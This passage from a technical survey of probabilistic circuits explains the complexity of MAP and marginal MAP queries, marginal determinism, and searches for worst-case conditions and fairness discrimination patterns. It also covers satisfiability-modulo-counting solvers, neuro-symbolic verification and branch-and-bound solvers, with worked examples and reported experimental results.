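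Choi and Darwiche also address an apparent contradiction. On Bayesian networks, deciding whether a marginal exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in PP. Deciding whether some state's probability exceeds a threshold is only NP-complete, and NP lies within PP. Yet on smooth and decomposable circuits, the supposedly harder problem takes linear time and the easier one is intractable. This is because the difficult computation happens while the circuit is being built. A compiler that turns a Bayesian network into such a circuit has in effect computed the answers to exponentially many marginal queries. The circuit stores these answers in a form that allows fast retrieval, but it does not store the answers to MAP queries.

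Someone who has the original network can still answer MAP queries with the compiler, but each query needs a new compilation. Choi and Darwiche encode the question of whether some state has a probability above t as a logical formula, compile the formula into a smooth and decomposable circuit, and check whether the circuit's total is positive. MAP remains a challenge for circuits learned directly from data, because no compiler produced them. Choi and Darwiche therefore argue that learning a circuit without determinism must bring a compensating benefit, such as a simpler learning algorithm, a smaller circuit or a better fit to the data.

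## Finding the most probable values of some of the variables

A driver might ask which combination of roads is most likely to be jammed on a Monday, whatever the time of day. In a model of days, times and roads, the day is then observed and the roads are the query, while the time is neither. Choi and colleagues use this example to introduce marginal MAP, the search for the most probable joint value of some variables after summing out the other unobserved ones. If e stands for the observed values, q for a joint value of the query variables and h for a joint value of the remaining, hidden variables, the query is

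$$\arg\max_{q}\;\sum_{h} p(q,h,e).$$

MAP is the special case without hidden variables, and an ordinary marginal is the special case without query variables.

Park and Darwiche motivate the query with fault diagnosis. Each part of a system has a variable for its health, and the examiner wants the most probable combination of healthy and faulty parts. The model also has variables of no interest to the examiner, such as the inputs and outputs of each part. Suppose an alarm goes off in a machine with two parts, and a model gives these probabilities once the alarm is taken into account:

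| State of the parts | Light load | Heavy load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Only part 1 faulty | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Both faulty | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Marginal MAP sums out the load and returns "both sound", with probability 0.40. MAP returns the largest single entry, which is "both faulty" under a heavy load, with probability 0.28. Considered separately, part 1 is probably faulty (0.60) and part 2 is probably sound (0.72), which gives the diagnosis "only part 1 faulty". Park and Darwiche note that practitioners typically use either MAP or these separate probabilities in place of marginal MAP. Here both shortcuts give wrong combinations, and different ones. The MAP answer also depends on which irrelevant variables the model contains. Without the load, MAP would return "both sound", although the probability of each fault would be the same.

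### Why determinism is not enough

Adding a variable Z that records the active component (A, B or C) makes the running example deterministic but requires one more input unit in each product. The enlarged circuit gives positive probability to five states.

| State (X1, X2, Z) | Probability |
|---|---|
| (0,0,A) | 0.40 |
| (1,1,B) | 0.24 |
| (1,1,C) | 0.24 |
| (1,0,B) | 0.06 |
| (0,1,C) | 0.06 |

The MAP state is (0,0,A). But if X1 and X2 are the query variables and Z is hidden, the two entries for (1,1) add up to 0.48, and the marginal MAP answer is (1,1). Summing out Z restores the original circuit and its overlap. Choi and Darwiche write that this step "will generally destroy determinism".

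The same construction works on every smooth and decomposable circuit. Each sum unit gets its own variable that records which input was chosen, and a few extra units keep the circuit smooth. Choi and Darwiche credit Peharz and colleagues with a polynomial-time method for this, and point out that the new circuit represents a different distribution, so its mode generally does not give the mode of the original. Marginal MAP on the new circuit does, if the original variables are the query and the recording variables are hidden, because summing out the recording variables restores the original distribution. A polynomial-time method for marginal MAP on deterministic circuits would therefore find the mode of any smooth and decomposable circuit, which is NP-hard. Marginal MAP is thus NP-hard even on smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuits, whose mode can be found in one pass.

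MAP can be much easier than marginal MAP, as the circuit that encodes the maximum independent set problem shows. If Z records the vertex that each product stands for, every state of the enlarged circuit that has positive probability has the same probability. Finding a MAP state is therefore trivial and gives no information about the graph's largest independent set. For the path of three vertices, there are five states with positive probability, each with probability 0.2. Marginal MAP with Z hidden returns (1,0,1), which has probability 0.4 and is the largest independent set.

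The limits on approximation also hold for deterministic circuits. Adding recording variables changes neither the most probable values of the original variables nor their joint probability, and it adds only one input unit to each product in the hard circuits of height two and three. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (m − 1)^ε on deterministic circuits of height two with m inner units, or a factor of 2^(s^ε) on deterministic circuits of height three and input size s, for any ε below 1.

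A naive Bayes model is a familiar example of this construction, with the class variable as Z. Choi and colleagues observe that a small deterministic circuit can represent any such model over discrete variables, and that marginal MAP on this circuit is easy when the query contains none or all of the variables. De Campos proved that the problem is NP-hard when the query contains every variable except the class variable. The difficulty of marginal MAP therefore does not steadily rise or fall with the number of query variables.

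### Bayesian networks, polytrees and circuits

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The table gives the complexity of three queries in their yes-or-no form, such as "Does some joint value of the query variables have probability above t?"

| Model | Marginal | MAP | Marginal MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Bayesian network | PP-complete | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
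| Polytree | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smooth and decomposable circuit | linear time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The same, and deterministic | linear time | linear time | NP-complete |

For general Bayesian networks, Park and Darwiche use the network of fair coins that encodes a formula. The query variables are the k variables to be set in the standard NP^PP problem, and the evidence is that the formula is true. If a fraction f of the settings of the other variables satisfies the formula under a given setting of the k variables, the joint probability of that setting and the evidence is f/2^k. The answer is "yes" exactly when this probability exceeds 1/2^(k+1) for some setting. For the formula "X1 or X2" with X1 as the query, the joint probability is 1/2 for X1=1 and 1/4 for X1=0. Only X1=1 exceeds the threshold of 1/4, so the answer is "yes". The problem stays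 this hard for networks with only binary variables, no evidence and all parameters close to 1/2.

A polytree is a Bayesian network whose graph has no cycles even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Marginals and MAP are easy on polytrees, but marginal MAP is not. To prove this, Park and Darwiche build a polytree that picks one clause of a formula at random, then goes through the variables one by one, tracking whether any of them has satisfied that clause. After summing out the choice of clause, the joint probability of an assignment and the event "clause satisfied" is proportional to the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. Finding the most probable assignment therefore means satisfying as many clauses as possible, which is NP-hard. The choice of clause plays the same role as Z, because summing it out combines many cases that would each be easy to handle separately.

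Simpler networks do not help much. De Campos (2011), in *New Complexity Results for MAP in Bayesian Networks*, proved that marginal MAP remains hard on binary polytrees and on simple trees, including naive Bayes models. A longer version, *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010), gives three separate constructions:

- polytrees of binary variables with at most two parents each, which encode the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums;
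- naive Bayes models whose variables may have any number of values, which encode the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible;
- trees shaped like a hidden Markov model, in which no variable has more than a fixed number of values.

De Campos gives an approximation method that gets as close to the best probability as one likes, provided that both the number of values per variable and the treewidth (a measure of how tangled a network is) stay below fixed limits. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the network and in the precision required. Researchers had generally thought this impossible. The earlier proof that marginal MAP on polytrees is hard to approximate did not rule it out, because that proof relies on variables with as many values as the formula has clauses. The hard circuits above likewise rely on a hidden variable with as many values as there are components. More recently,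 *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2020) reported experiments on trees of binary variables which suggest that some special cases may be tractable.

On smooth and decomposable circuits, marginal MAP is in NP because one upward pass is enough to check a proposed answer. The pass sums out the hidden variables and gives the answer's exact probability. Finding the best answer is still hard. On a general Bayesian network, even checking a proposed answer is PP-complete.

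Because checking a candidate takes little compute, small queries are also easy. With ten binary query variables, scoring all 1,024 joint values takes 1,024 passes, however many hidden variables there are. With 20 it takes about a million passes, and with 100 it is infeasible.

A query can also be easy because its best joint value has a high probability. Kwisthout (2015) lists this, together with low treewidth and few values per variable, among the conditions that make marginal MAP tractable on Bayesian networks. On a circuit, a high probability helps because random sampling is likely to find the best value. If that value has probability 0.01, 300 random draws include it with a probability of about 95 per cent, and one pass per distinct draw gives its exact probability. These exact probabilities can be enough to prove that the best value found is the best overall. In the example with Z, once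 the draws include (1,1) at 0.48 and (0,0) at 0.40, all other values share the remaining 0.12, so none can be more probable than (1,1). With a hundred query variables, though, the best joint value is often so improbable that sampling would almost never find it.

### Folding hidden variables into the weights

The reduction by Mei and colleagues, which leaves a smaller circuit over the query variables alone, takes one pass over the original circuit.

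1. Working upwards from the inputs, it computes the output of every unit that depends only on observed and hidden variables, using the observed values and summing out the hidden ones.
2. It multiplies each of these numbers into the weight of the sum unit above, passing through any product unit on the way.
3. It deletes the units that it has just evaluated.

Suppose X2=1 is observed in the circuit with Z, Z is hidden and X1 is the query. The input units for Z contribute 1 each. The input units for X2 contribute 0 in A, 0.8 in B and 1 in C, so the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0, 0.24 and 0.30, and only the input units for X1 are left under the products. X1 is always 1 in B and is 1 with probability 0.8 in C, so the new circuit gives X1=1 a value of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and X1=0 a value of 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06. These are the probabilities of (1,1) and (0,1) in the original distribution.

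The new circuit gives every joint value of the query variables the same probability as the original circuit did. On circuits without determinism, marginal MAP is therefore no harder than MAP, either to solve exactly or to approximate.

The reduction can destroy determinism, the property that made MAP easy. Determinism guarantees that at most one input of a sum unit is non-zero for each complete state. Two inputs may differ only in the values of a hidden variable that they allow, so summing out even one variable can make them overlap, as B and C do once the algorithm deletes the input units for Z. Fixing an observed variable at one value cannot make a second input non-zero, so MAP with evidence remains easy on a deterministic circuit.

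### Determinism for a chosen set of variables

A sum unit is marginally deterministic for a set Q of variables if, after all other variables are summed out, at most one of its inputs is non-zero for each joint value of Q. A circuit is marginally deterministic for Q if this holds for every sum unit that depends on at least one variable in Q. Sum units that depend only on the other variables may have several non-zero inputs.

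If a smooth and decomposable circuit has this property, a single upward pass answers marginal MAP for Q. Each sum unit that depends on a variable in Q outputs its largest weighted input, and every other sum unit still adds. Input units take their maximum over a query variable, their total over a hidden variable and their actual value for an observed one. Choi and colleagues prove the method correct by following the maximum up the circuit. At a sum unit with weights $w_k$ and inputs $p_k$, the hidden variables already summed out,

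$$\max_q \sum_k w_k\,p_k(q)=\max_q\max_k w_k\,p_k(q)=\max_k w_k\max_q p_k(q).$$

The first equality requires the property, which ensures that at most one term of the sum is non-zero for each q. The factors of a product unit share no variables, so one can sum and maximise each factor separately.

If the query in the circuit with Z is X1 and Z, then X2 is hidden. Each of the three components has a different value of Z, so the root is marginally deterministic for X1 and Z. The pass sets the input units for X2 to 1 and takes the most probable value of X1 in each component, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for A, 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for B and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for C. It correctly returns X1=0 with Z=A, which has probability 0.40.

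The guarantee does not hold for every pair of variables in this circuit. If X1 and X2 are the query and Z is hidden, the condition fails because B and C are both non-zero at (1,1) after summing out Z. The same kind of pass then returns (0,0) with a value of 0.40, but the correct answer is (1,1), with probability 0.48.

Choi and colleagues also show that a circuit that fails the condition can still allow a fast answer. One example is a sum unit over two products with different factors for X1 and the same factor for X2. Both products are non-zero for every value of X2, so the sum unit is not marginally deterministic for X2. But the distribution is a mixture over X1 multiplied by the shared factor, so maximising that factor gives the most probable value of X2. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions a one-pass method needs.

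Ordinary determinism is marginal determinism for the set of all variables. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) points out that neither property implies the other for a smaller set. The circuit with Z is deterministic but not marginally deterministic for X1 and X2. Conversely, a circuit that multiplies an input over a variable Y by a mixture with overlapping components over other variables is not deterministic, but it is marginally deterministic for Y because no sum unit depends on Y. If a single sum unit meets the condition for a set, it also meets it for every larger set, since extra variables can only help to tell its inputs apart. This may not hold for a whole circuit, because the condition applies to more sum units when the set is larger.

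### Why one circuit cannot serve every query

Choi and colleagues show that if a circuit is marginally deterministic for every set of query variables and gives every state a positive probability, it must treat all variables as independent, so it is of little use.

Suppose a sum unit over X1 and X2 has two non-zero inputs and is marginally deterministic for each variable alone. Any value of X1 or X2 that is possible under one input is then impossible under the other, so a state that combines an X1 value from one input with an X2 value from the other has probability zero. For example, a sum unit that mixes (0,0) with (1,1) is marginally deterministic for each variable but makes (0,1) and (1,0) impossible. The running example gives all four states a positive probability, so no circuit for it can contain such a sum unit.

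Wang and Kwiatkowska prove more generally that if a sum unit is marginally deterministic for two sets, neither of which contains the other, but not for the variables they share, then the part of the circuit below it must give some states probability zero. They consider this undesirable in a model learned from data, because excluding states only to make computation easier can bias the model. They therefore assign one set to each group of sum units with the same scope, and make each unit in the group marginally deterministic for that set, and so for every set that contains it.

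Among existing types of circuit, probabilistic sentential decision diagrams come closest to offering a choice of query sets. These are structured-decomposable circuits in which each sum unit distinguishes its inputs by the variables on one side of the split below it. In an example with four variables, Wang and Kwiatkowska find that such a diagram guarantees marginal determinism for three sets: the first two variables, the first three, and all four. A circuit with only structured decomposability and determinism guarantees it only for the set of all four. Four variables have 15 non-empty subsets, so neither type of circuit guarantees marginal determinism for most of the possible query sets.

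The three guaranteed sets are nested, which reflects the order in which the diagram settles its variables. Order also matters for standard algorithms on Bayesian networks, which remove variables one at a time. They can use any order for marginals and MAP, but for marginal MAP they must in effect sum out all the hidden variables before maximising over the query variables. Park and Darwiche measured the effect of this restriction on 100 random networks of 100 variables. Without it, the largest table had at most about 500,000 entries. With it and 25 query variables, the largest table had between about 8 million and 34 billion. In a circuit, the equivalent is to put the sum units that decide query variables above those that decide hidden ones. Early one-pass methods for marginal MAP on circuits required this arrangement, and Choi and colleagues relaxed this requirement.

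The builder therefore has to choose the query variables before building the circuit. Wang and Kwiatkowska's MDNets architecture can impose marginal determinism for chosen sets during construction. In *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*, Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2022) call enforcing the property on an arbitrary circuit that is already built intractable, and note that success would make only one query set easy. Their solver instead removes parts of the circuit that cannot affect the answer to the current query, and has to start again for each new one.

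## Searching for the worst case over conditions

An examiner may want to know whether any circumstances make a bad outcome likely. On a circuit, a condition fixes the values of some variables, and the question is whether some condition c gives an outcome o a probability above a threshold t. The answer depends on which probability one means. Suppose a model distinguishes two situations in which harm can occur:

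| Situation | Probability | Harm rate | Probability of situation and harm together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0300 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

A search for the highest joint probability, P(o,c), returns A, which accounts for 33 times as much harm as B. Someone deciding where to spend a prevention budget needs this answer. A search for the highest conditional probability, P(o|c), returns B, which is the answer needed to check that a system is never dangerous.

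Searching for the condition c that maximizes the joint probability P(o,c) is marginal MAP with the outcome o as evidence, provided the variables that c fixes are chosen in advance. If the search can also choose the variables, the problem becomes trivial. Fixing another variable can never raise P(o,c), so the empty condition is always optimal.

The conditional probability P(o|c) is a weighted average of the probabilities obtained by also fixing another variable, so at least one value of that variable keeps the probability the same or raises it. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) proves this as a lemma. The highest conditional probability over all conditions is therefore always reached by some condition that fixes all the remaining variables.

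### The sign of a difference

For any condition with positive probability, P(o|c) is above t exactly when

$$P(o,c)-t\,P(c)>0.$$

Both terms are marginals. One upward pass can carry two numbers through each unit, one with the outcome fixed and one with the outcome summed out, so one pass checks one condition. With t = 0.5, the difference is 0.03 − 0.15 = −0.12 for A and 0.0009 − 0.0005 = +0.0004 for B. Only the sign matters, and an additive error of 0.01 in either marginal could reverse it for B.

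The search is hard because there are so many conditions. With 200 binary inputs, there are about 2.5 × 10⁹ ways to choose five inputs and 32 ways to set each five, or about 8.1 × 10¹⁰ conditions. At a millisecond per pass, checking them all would take one processor about two and a half years, or a thousand processors about a day. If conditions can be any size, there are 3²⁰⁰ of them, or about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵, because each input can be 0, 1 or left open.

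If the number of inputs in a condition has a fixed limit, the number of conditions grows only polynomially with the total number of inputs, so the search is tractable on every smooth and decomposable circuit. By the averaging argument, checking all conditions on exactly five inputs is enough to find the highest rate among conditions on five or fewer. But the limit appears in the exponent, so the search soon becomes impractical. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ conditions on ten of 200 inputs, and checking them all would take the same processor about 700 million years.

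The limited search can also miss the problem entirely. Suppose the inputs are independent fair coin flips, and harm is certain when 20 particular inputs all equal 1 and has probability 0.01 otherwise. Fixing five of those 20 inputs to 1 raises the rate of harm from about 1 per cent to only 1.003 per cent, so even a search over every condition that fixes five inputs would find nothing alarming.

### Why the unlimited question is hard

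Without a limit, the conditional question is NP-complete on smooth and decomposable circuits. This follows in a few lines from the hardness of MAP. Take a circuit p over n binary variables and add a binary outcome D. When D = 1, p generates the variables, and when D = 0, n fair coins generate them. If D = 1 has weight w, then

$$P(D{=}1\mid x)=\frac{w\,p(x)}{w\,p(x)+(1-w)\,2^{-n}}.$$

This value rises with p(x), so the worst condition for D = 1 is the mode of p. In the running example with w = 0.5, the value is 0.66 at (1,1), 0.62 at (0,0) and 0.19 at the other two states. For any t strictly between 0 and 1, some w makes the conditional probability exceed t exactly when p(x) exceeds a given value k. Leaving some variables open cannot raise the maximum, by the averaging argument. A fast method for the conditional question would therefore also decide whether some state has probability above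 k, a problem Choi and Darwiche proved NP-complete. The conditional question is also in NP, because one pass checks a proposed condition. Its complement, the claim that no condition exceeds t, is coNP-complete.

If the harm rate never exceeds t, then t·P(c) − P(o,c) is never negative. This expression is a circuit with a negative weight at its root. Ordinary circuits cannot output a negative number because all their weights are non-negative, but a circuit with negative weights may. *Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (Agarwal and Bläser, 2024) shows that testing whether a circuit with negative weights computes a probability distribution is NP-hard. The reduction from MAP shows that the sign of a difference between two marginals is hard to determine. Agarwal and Bläser's theorem alone does not show this, because their circuits need not be decomposable.

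### Structure that makes the worst condition easy to find

In a naive Bayes model with a binary decision, one can find the worst condition in linear time. The odds of the decision are the prior odds multiplied by one factor per observed feature. Each factor is the probability of the feature's value under one decision divided by its probability under the other, so one can pick the best value of each feature separately. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact.

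Selvam and colleagues extend this to more general circuits. They assume that the decision variable sits at the root, so that the circuit splits into one subcircuit per decision, and that the two subcircuits are deterministic and compatible. Their algorithm then finds the largest ratio between the two outputs, working upwards on pairs of units:

1. For two product units, which split the variables in the same way, it multiplies the best ratios of the matching factors.
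2. For two sum units, it tries every pair of inputs, multiplies the best ratio of each pair by the ratio of their weights, and keeps the largest. This is exact because, at any state, determinism leaves at most one non-zero input on each side.

The computation takes time at most quadratic in the size of the circuit. If the highest rate it finds is below t, this one computation proves that no condition of any size reaches t.

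The result is exact only if the condition may use all the remaining variables. Some may have to be excluded, for instance because nobody can observe them when the system is in use. Summing them out can destroy determinism, as it does in marginal MAP. The restricted question is NP-hard again, which follows from applying the reduction above to a deterministic mixture whose recording variable stays hidden. The unrestricted maximum is still a valid upper bound, but often a pessimistic one. A complete state of 200 variables usually has a tiny probability, and the circuit's conditional probability there may be based on no data. An examiner can require a minimum P(c), but the averaging argument then fails, because the more specific condition that keeps the rate high may fall below the minimum.

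### Discrimination patterns

Fairness audits ask a related question about the effect of disclosing a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race. Let d be a favourable decision, x the values of some sensitive attributes, and y the values of some other features. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues define x and y as a discrimination pattern if

$$|P(d\mid x,y)-P(d\mid y)|>\delta$$

for a chosen threshold δ. A model without any such pattern is δ-fair. Since a probabilistic model can decide with some features missing, the definition covers every subset of features that a person might have disclosed.

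Disclosing a sensitive attribute can change the probability of a decision more when the record is partial than when it is complete. In a small naive Bayes example with one sensitive attribute and two other features, Choi, Farnadi and colleagues find that disclosing the attribute changes this probability by at most 0.109 when nothing else is known, and by at most 0.167 when both other features are known. When only one particular feature is known, the change can be 0.225. With a threshold of δ = 0.2, an audit of only complete records would miss this pattern. The averaging argument applies to a single conditional probability, not to the difference between two.

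Selvam and colleagues call certifying fairness "a very hard problem" but give no proof. For smooth and decomposable circuits, a proof follows from the threshold question. Let the sensitive attribute be a fair coin, and let the favourable decision require heads and an event E that depends only on the other features. Disclosing heads raises the probability of the decision from P(E|y)/2 to P(E|y), and disclosing tails lowers it to zero. A pattern therefore exists exactly when P(E|y) exceeds 2δ for some y, so certifying fairness on these circuits is coNP-complete for any δ below 0.5. The reduction does not cover the deterministic circuits on which Selvam and colleagues run their search. For those, the only evidence of difficulty is the time the search takes.

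Selvam and colleagues' exact method is a branch-and-bound search. It fixes one feature at a time, computes the score of the current pattern, and bounds the score of every pattern that extends it. The bound takes the highest rate that any extension of (x, y) can reach and subtracts the lowest that any extension of y can reach, then does the same with highest and lowest swapped. The two extremes may come from different extensions, so the bound can be too high but never too low. If the bound does not exceed δ, the search skips the whole branch. They give a worst-case running time of 2ⁿ·|C|² for n attributes and a circuit of size |C|. The base of 2 looks too small, because even a non-sensitive binary feature has three options (0, 1 and undisclosed).

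The search was tested on circuits learned from three datasets: COMPAS, for predicting reoffending, and Income and Adult, for predicting income levels. To find the single most discriminating pattern, it examined 2.7 times fewer patterns than full enumeration on COMPAS, 1.2 times fewer on Income and 1.3 times fewer on Adult. On COMPAS, which has seven features, the search took 24.4 seconds and enumeration took 40.2 seconds. When patterns were ranked by a score that also reflects how common they are, the saving rose to as much as 24 times on Adult but fell to at most 2.2 times on COMPAS, and the results on Income were mixed.

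The second method gives up certification for speed. It starts with no features fixed, scores every way of adding one value, and picks one at random with a probability proportional to its score, until all features have values. It then starts again. A refined version also learns from earlier runs which additions tend to lead to high scores. Selvam and colleagues ran this version and the exact search for the same time, with δ = 0.05:

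| Dataset | Features (sensitive + other) | Units in circuit | Time limit | Patterns found, exact / sampling | Highest score, exact / sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 + 3 | 89 | 3 s | 347 / 751 | 0.2236 / 0.2230 |
| Income | 2 + 6 | 119 | 5 s | 209 / 1,090 | 0.1076 / 0.1658 |
| Adult | 4 + 9 | 291 | 600 s | 37,167 / 113,763 | 0.6725 / 0.6871 |

After ten minutes on a circuit with 291 units and 13 features, the exact search had not found the worst pattern. Every pattern that sampling finds is real, because the method computes the pattern's score exactly from the circuit. But if sampling finds none, the model may still be unfair, and Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for the method. The speed of sampling also varies a lot. Over ten trials on COMPAS, it examined on average 26 times fewer patterns than enumeration before finding the worst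 one, but the standard deviation of that factor was 54.

The search also found problems that common fairness measures miss. Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on COMPAS data before and after a standard repair method reduced differences between groups. At one repair setting, the gap in favourable decisions between groups fell from 0.183 to 0.019, and the gap in error rates fell from 0.752 to zero. The circuit trained on the repaired data still had 659 patterns with scores above 0.05, the highest at 0.225, compared with 3,866 and a maximum of 0.372 for the circuit trained on the original data.

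Lists this long need summarising, and the choice of summary again raises the contrast between situations A and B. In a naive Bayes model of COMPAS, Choi, Farnadi and colleagues found that the most discriminating pattern has a score of 0.42 but applies to only 0.02 per cent of people. They therefore also rank patterns by how much the distribution would have to change to remove them. The top pattern in that ranking has a score of 0.19 and applies to 3.33 per cent of people. Selvam and colleagues keep the patterns that no other pattern beats on both score and probability. For one COMPAS circuit with 1,164 patterns scoring above 0.1, this leaves 28.

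### Satisfiability modulo counting

Satisfiability modulo counting is a more general formulation that combines logical rules with probability thresholds. A solver looks for values of decision variables that satisfy a logical formula, in which some variables are true exactly when a marginal reaches a fixed threshold or when one marginal is at least as large as another. The second form can express the conditional question by using the decision variables to describe the condition c and comparing P(o,c) with t·P(c). The formula can also exclude conditions that are impossible or irrelevant.

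Li, Jiang and Xue (2025) note in *An Exact Solver for Satisfiability Modulo Counting with Probabilistic Circuits* that the general problem is NP^PP-complete. If the distributions are already smooth and decomposable circuits, each candidate can be checked in one pass, so the problem is in NP. It is still NP-hard because ordinary satisfiability is a special case.

Earlier exact solvers alternate between two programs. One proposes a complete set of values that satisfies the formula, and the other computes the marginal. If the marginal is too low, the first program proposes another set. When no solution exists, this loop has to go through every candidate. The solver by Li and colleagues, Koco-SMC, first compiles the distributions into circuits and then bounds each marginal while most of the decision variables are still open. It does this in one upward pass, with different values at the input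 units:

- an input over a decided variable outputs the probability of the chosen value;
- an input over an undecided variable outputs its highest probability for the upper bound and its lowest for the lower bound;
- an input over a variable to be summed out outputs 1.

Sum and product units work as usual. The bounds need only smoothness and decomposability. Once all decision variables have values, both bounds equal the exact marginal.

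In the running example, suppose the solver looks for a state with probability at least 0.47. Before it sets any variables, the upper bound is 0.88. Setting X1 = 0 lowers the bound to 0.4 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.46, so the solver rejects both states with X1 = 0 without trying any value of X2. It records the conflict as a logical rule so that it doesn't make the same choice again, then backtracks. With X1 = 1 the upper bound is 0.48, and setting X2 = 1 gives a state with probability 0.48, which meets the threshold.

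Li and colleagues tested Koco-SMC on 1,350 problems. They combined 50 probabilistic models from inference competitions with nine formulas that encode the colouring of a grid with three colours, using 75 to 675 variables, and varied the threshold. Koco-SMC solved 45 per cent of the problems within 10 seconds, a share that the earlier exact solvers took three hours to reach, and 85 per cent within three hours. For problems that take around ten minutes, turning off the bounds made the solver about ten times slower. Its gain over the older solvers was greatest when the threshold was too high for any solution to exist, which is the result an auditor wants when checking that a model is safe.

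These times do not carry over directly to conditional questions, because every test problem compared one marginal with a fixed number, while a conditional question compares P(o,c) with t·P(c). When the solver bounds these two separately, the bounds may come from different completions of the condition, so it may have to fix more variables before it can reject a branch. In two case studies on supply chains and delivery routes, Li and colleagues moved the threshold in small steps until no solution remained. An auditor could raise t in the same way to bracket the worst harm rate between two neighbouring values.

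### Circuits behind a neural network

Recent verification work also treats small changes to a neural network's input as the condition. The network takes an image and outputs probabilities for a few facts, and a circuit combines them into the probability that some rule holds. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) bounds how far one such system's output can be from an ideal system's. The bound is the sum of the network's error in recognizing attributes and the circuit's error, so it limits the total error but does not identify the worst input.

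Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) search for the worst case directly in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. If each pixel may change by at most ε, each probability that enters the circuit lies in an interval. The circuit's output is linear in each of these probabilities separately, so its extremes occur where every probability is at one end of its interval. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ such combinations to check, and each takes one pass through the circuit. They show that finding the exact extremes is NP^#P-hard starting from the logical formula. Compiling the formula once into a circuit still leaves an NP problem to solve for every image.

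They therefore use interval arithmetic, which passes an upper and a lower bound through the network and the circuit. Their driving example requires a car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and has the polynomial (1 − car)(1 − red)·accelerate + brake. Suppose "car" and "red" lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and "brake" between 0.6 and 0.9. "Accelerate" is 1 − brake, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.096, which is impossible for a probability. The bound is too high because it combines the maximum values of "accelerate" and "brake", which can't occur together. The true maximum is 0.949. These bounds are always valid, but they can fail to prove a property that holds.

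In tests on adding handwritten digits, the looseness of the bounds only slightly reduced the share of cases certified. With five digits and ε = 0.001, Manginas and colleagues certified 76.7 per cent of the test cases using intervals throughout, against 78.3 per cent when an exact solver handled the circuit. At ε = 0.01, the version with the exact solver verified no case with five or six digits within 72 hours, while the interval method finished in every setting. On dashcam images, where the networks are much larger than the circuit, the interval method took about 0.09 seconds per image. It certified 96.8 per cent of images at ε = 0.00001, 82.6 per cent at 0.0001 and none at 0.001. Because the bounds are loose, the failure to certify any image at 0.001 does not mean that a change of that size would make the system break its rules.

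## What solvers find and what they can prove

The hardness theorems for MAP and marginal MAP are about the worst circuits in a class, which their proofs build from graphs and logical formulas. Circuits learned from data may be much easier, and an application may only need a good state within a few seconds. Experiments partly support this. On many learned circuits, fast methods return states that no other method improves on. Solvers take far longer to prove that no better state exists, and often they don't finish.

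One upward pass computes the probability of a reported state, however the solver found it, and this probability is a lower bound on that of the mode. On a deterministic circuit, a single max-product pass is enough to prove that no state is more probable. On smooth and decomposable circuits in general, deciding whether such a claim holds is coNP-complete, so unless NP = coNP, some true claims of this kind have no short proof in any format.

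### Proof by branch and bound

An exact solver proves that a state is the most probable by ruling out every alternative. Mei and colleagues' solver keeps the best state found so far, fixes one variable at a time, and discards a branch once it shows that no state in it is more probable. Its simplest test, marginal checking, adds up the probabilities of all states in the branch in one upward pass. If the total is no greater than the probability of the best state so far, no state in the branch can be more probable.

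Forward checking applies the same test to every value of every undecided variable. The derivatives of the circuit's output give all these totals together in linear time. The solver deletes each value that fails and repeats the test, because each deletion lowers the other totals. In the running example, suppose the solver has already found (1,1), with probability 0.48. The states with X1=0 have a total probability of 0.46, and so do those with X2=0, so forward checking deletes both values and leaves only (1,1). If the solver starts from (0,0), with probability 0.40, every value passes the test and the solver has to branch.

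Mei and colleagues refine the solver to branch on the variable with the fewest remaining values and try the most promising value first. Every few levels, it also folds the decided variables into the weights, which shrinks the circuit for the rest of the branch.

The tests used circuits learned from 20 datasets with the LearnSPN method. The datasets have 16 to 1,556 variables, and the circuits have 6,471 to about 2.6 million connections. Each dataset had 1,000 generated problems, with 30 per cent of the variables as the query, 30 per cent observed and 40 per cent hidden, and the solver had ten minutes per problem. The solver finished all 1,000 problems on six datasets, between 8 and 980 on six others, and none on the remaining eight.

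Mei and colleagues summarise this as handling up to 1,000 variables and 150,000 connections, but the two limits come from different circuits. The Ad circuit has 1,556 variables and 126,831 connections, while the Accidents circuit has 147,599 connections but only 111 variables. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, as the solver finished only 340 of the 1,000 problems on the Netflix circuit, which has 100 variables and 74,510 connections. The solver's refinements matter more than size. On Ad, marginal checking alone finished no problems, forward checking finished 373, and the full solver finished 980.

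Both tests have a weak point because they compare the probability of one state with the total probability of many. In a circuit of 100 independent fair coins, every state is a mode with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A branch with 50 coins fixed has a larger total probability, 2⁻⁵⁰, so the solver can't discard it and goes through all 2¹⁰⁰ states.

### Shrinking the circuit until the bounds meet

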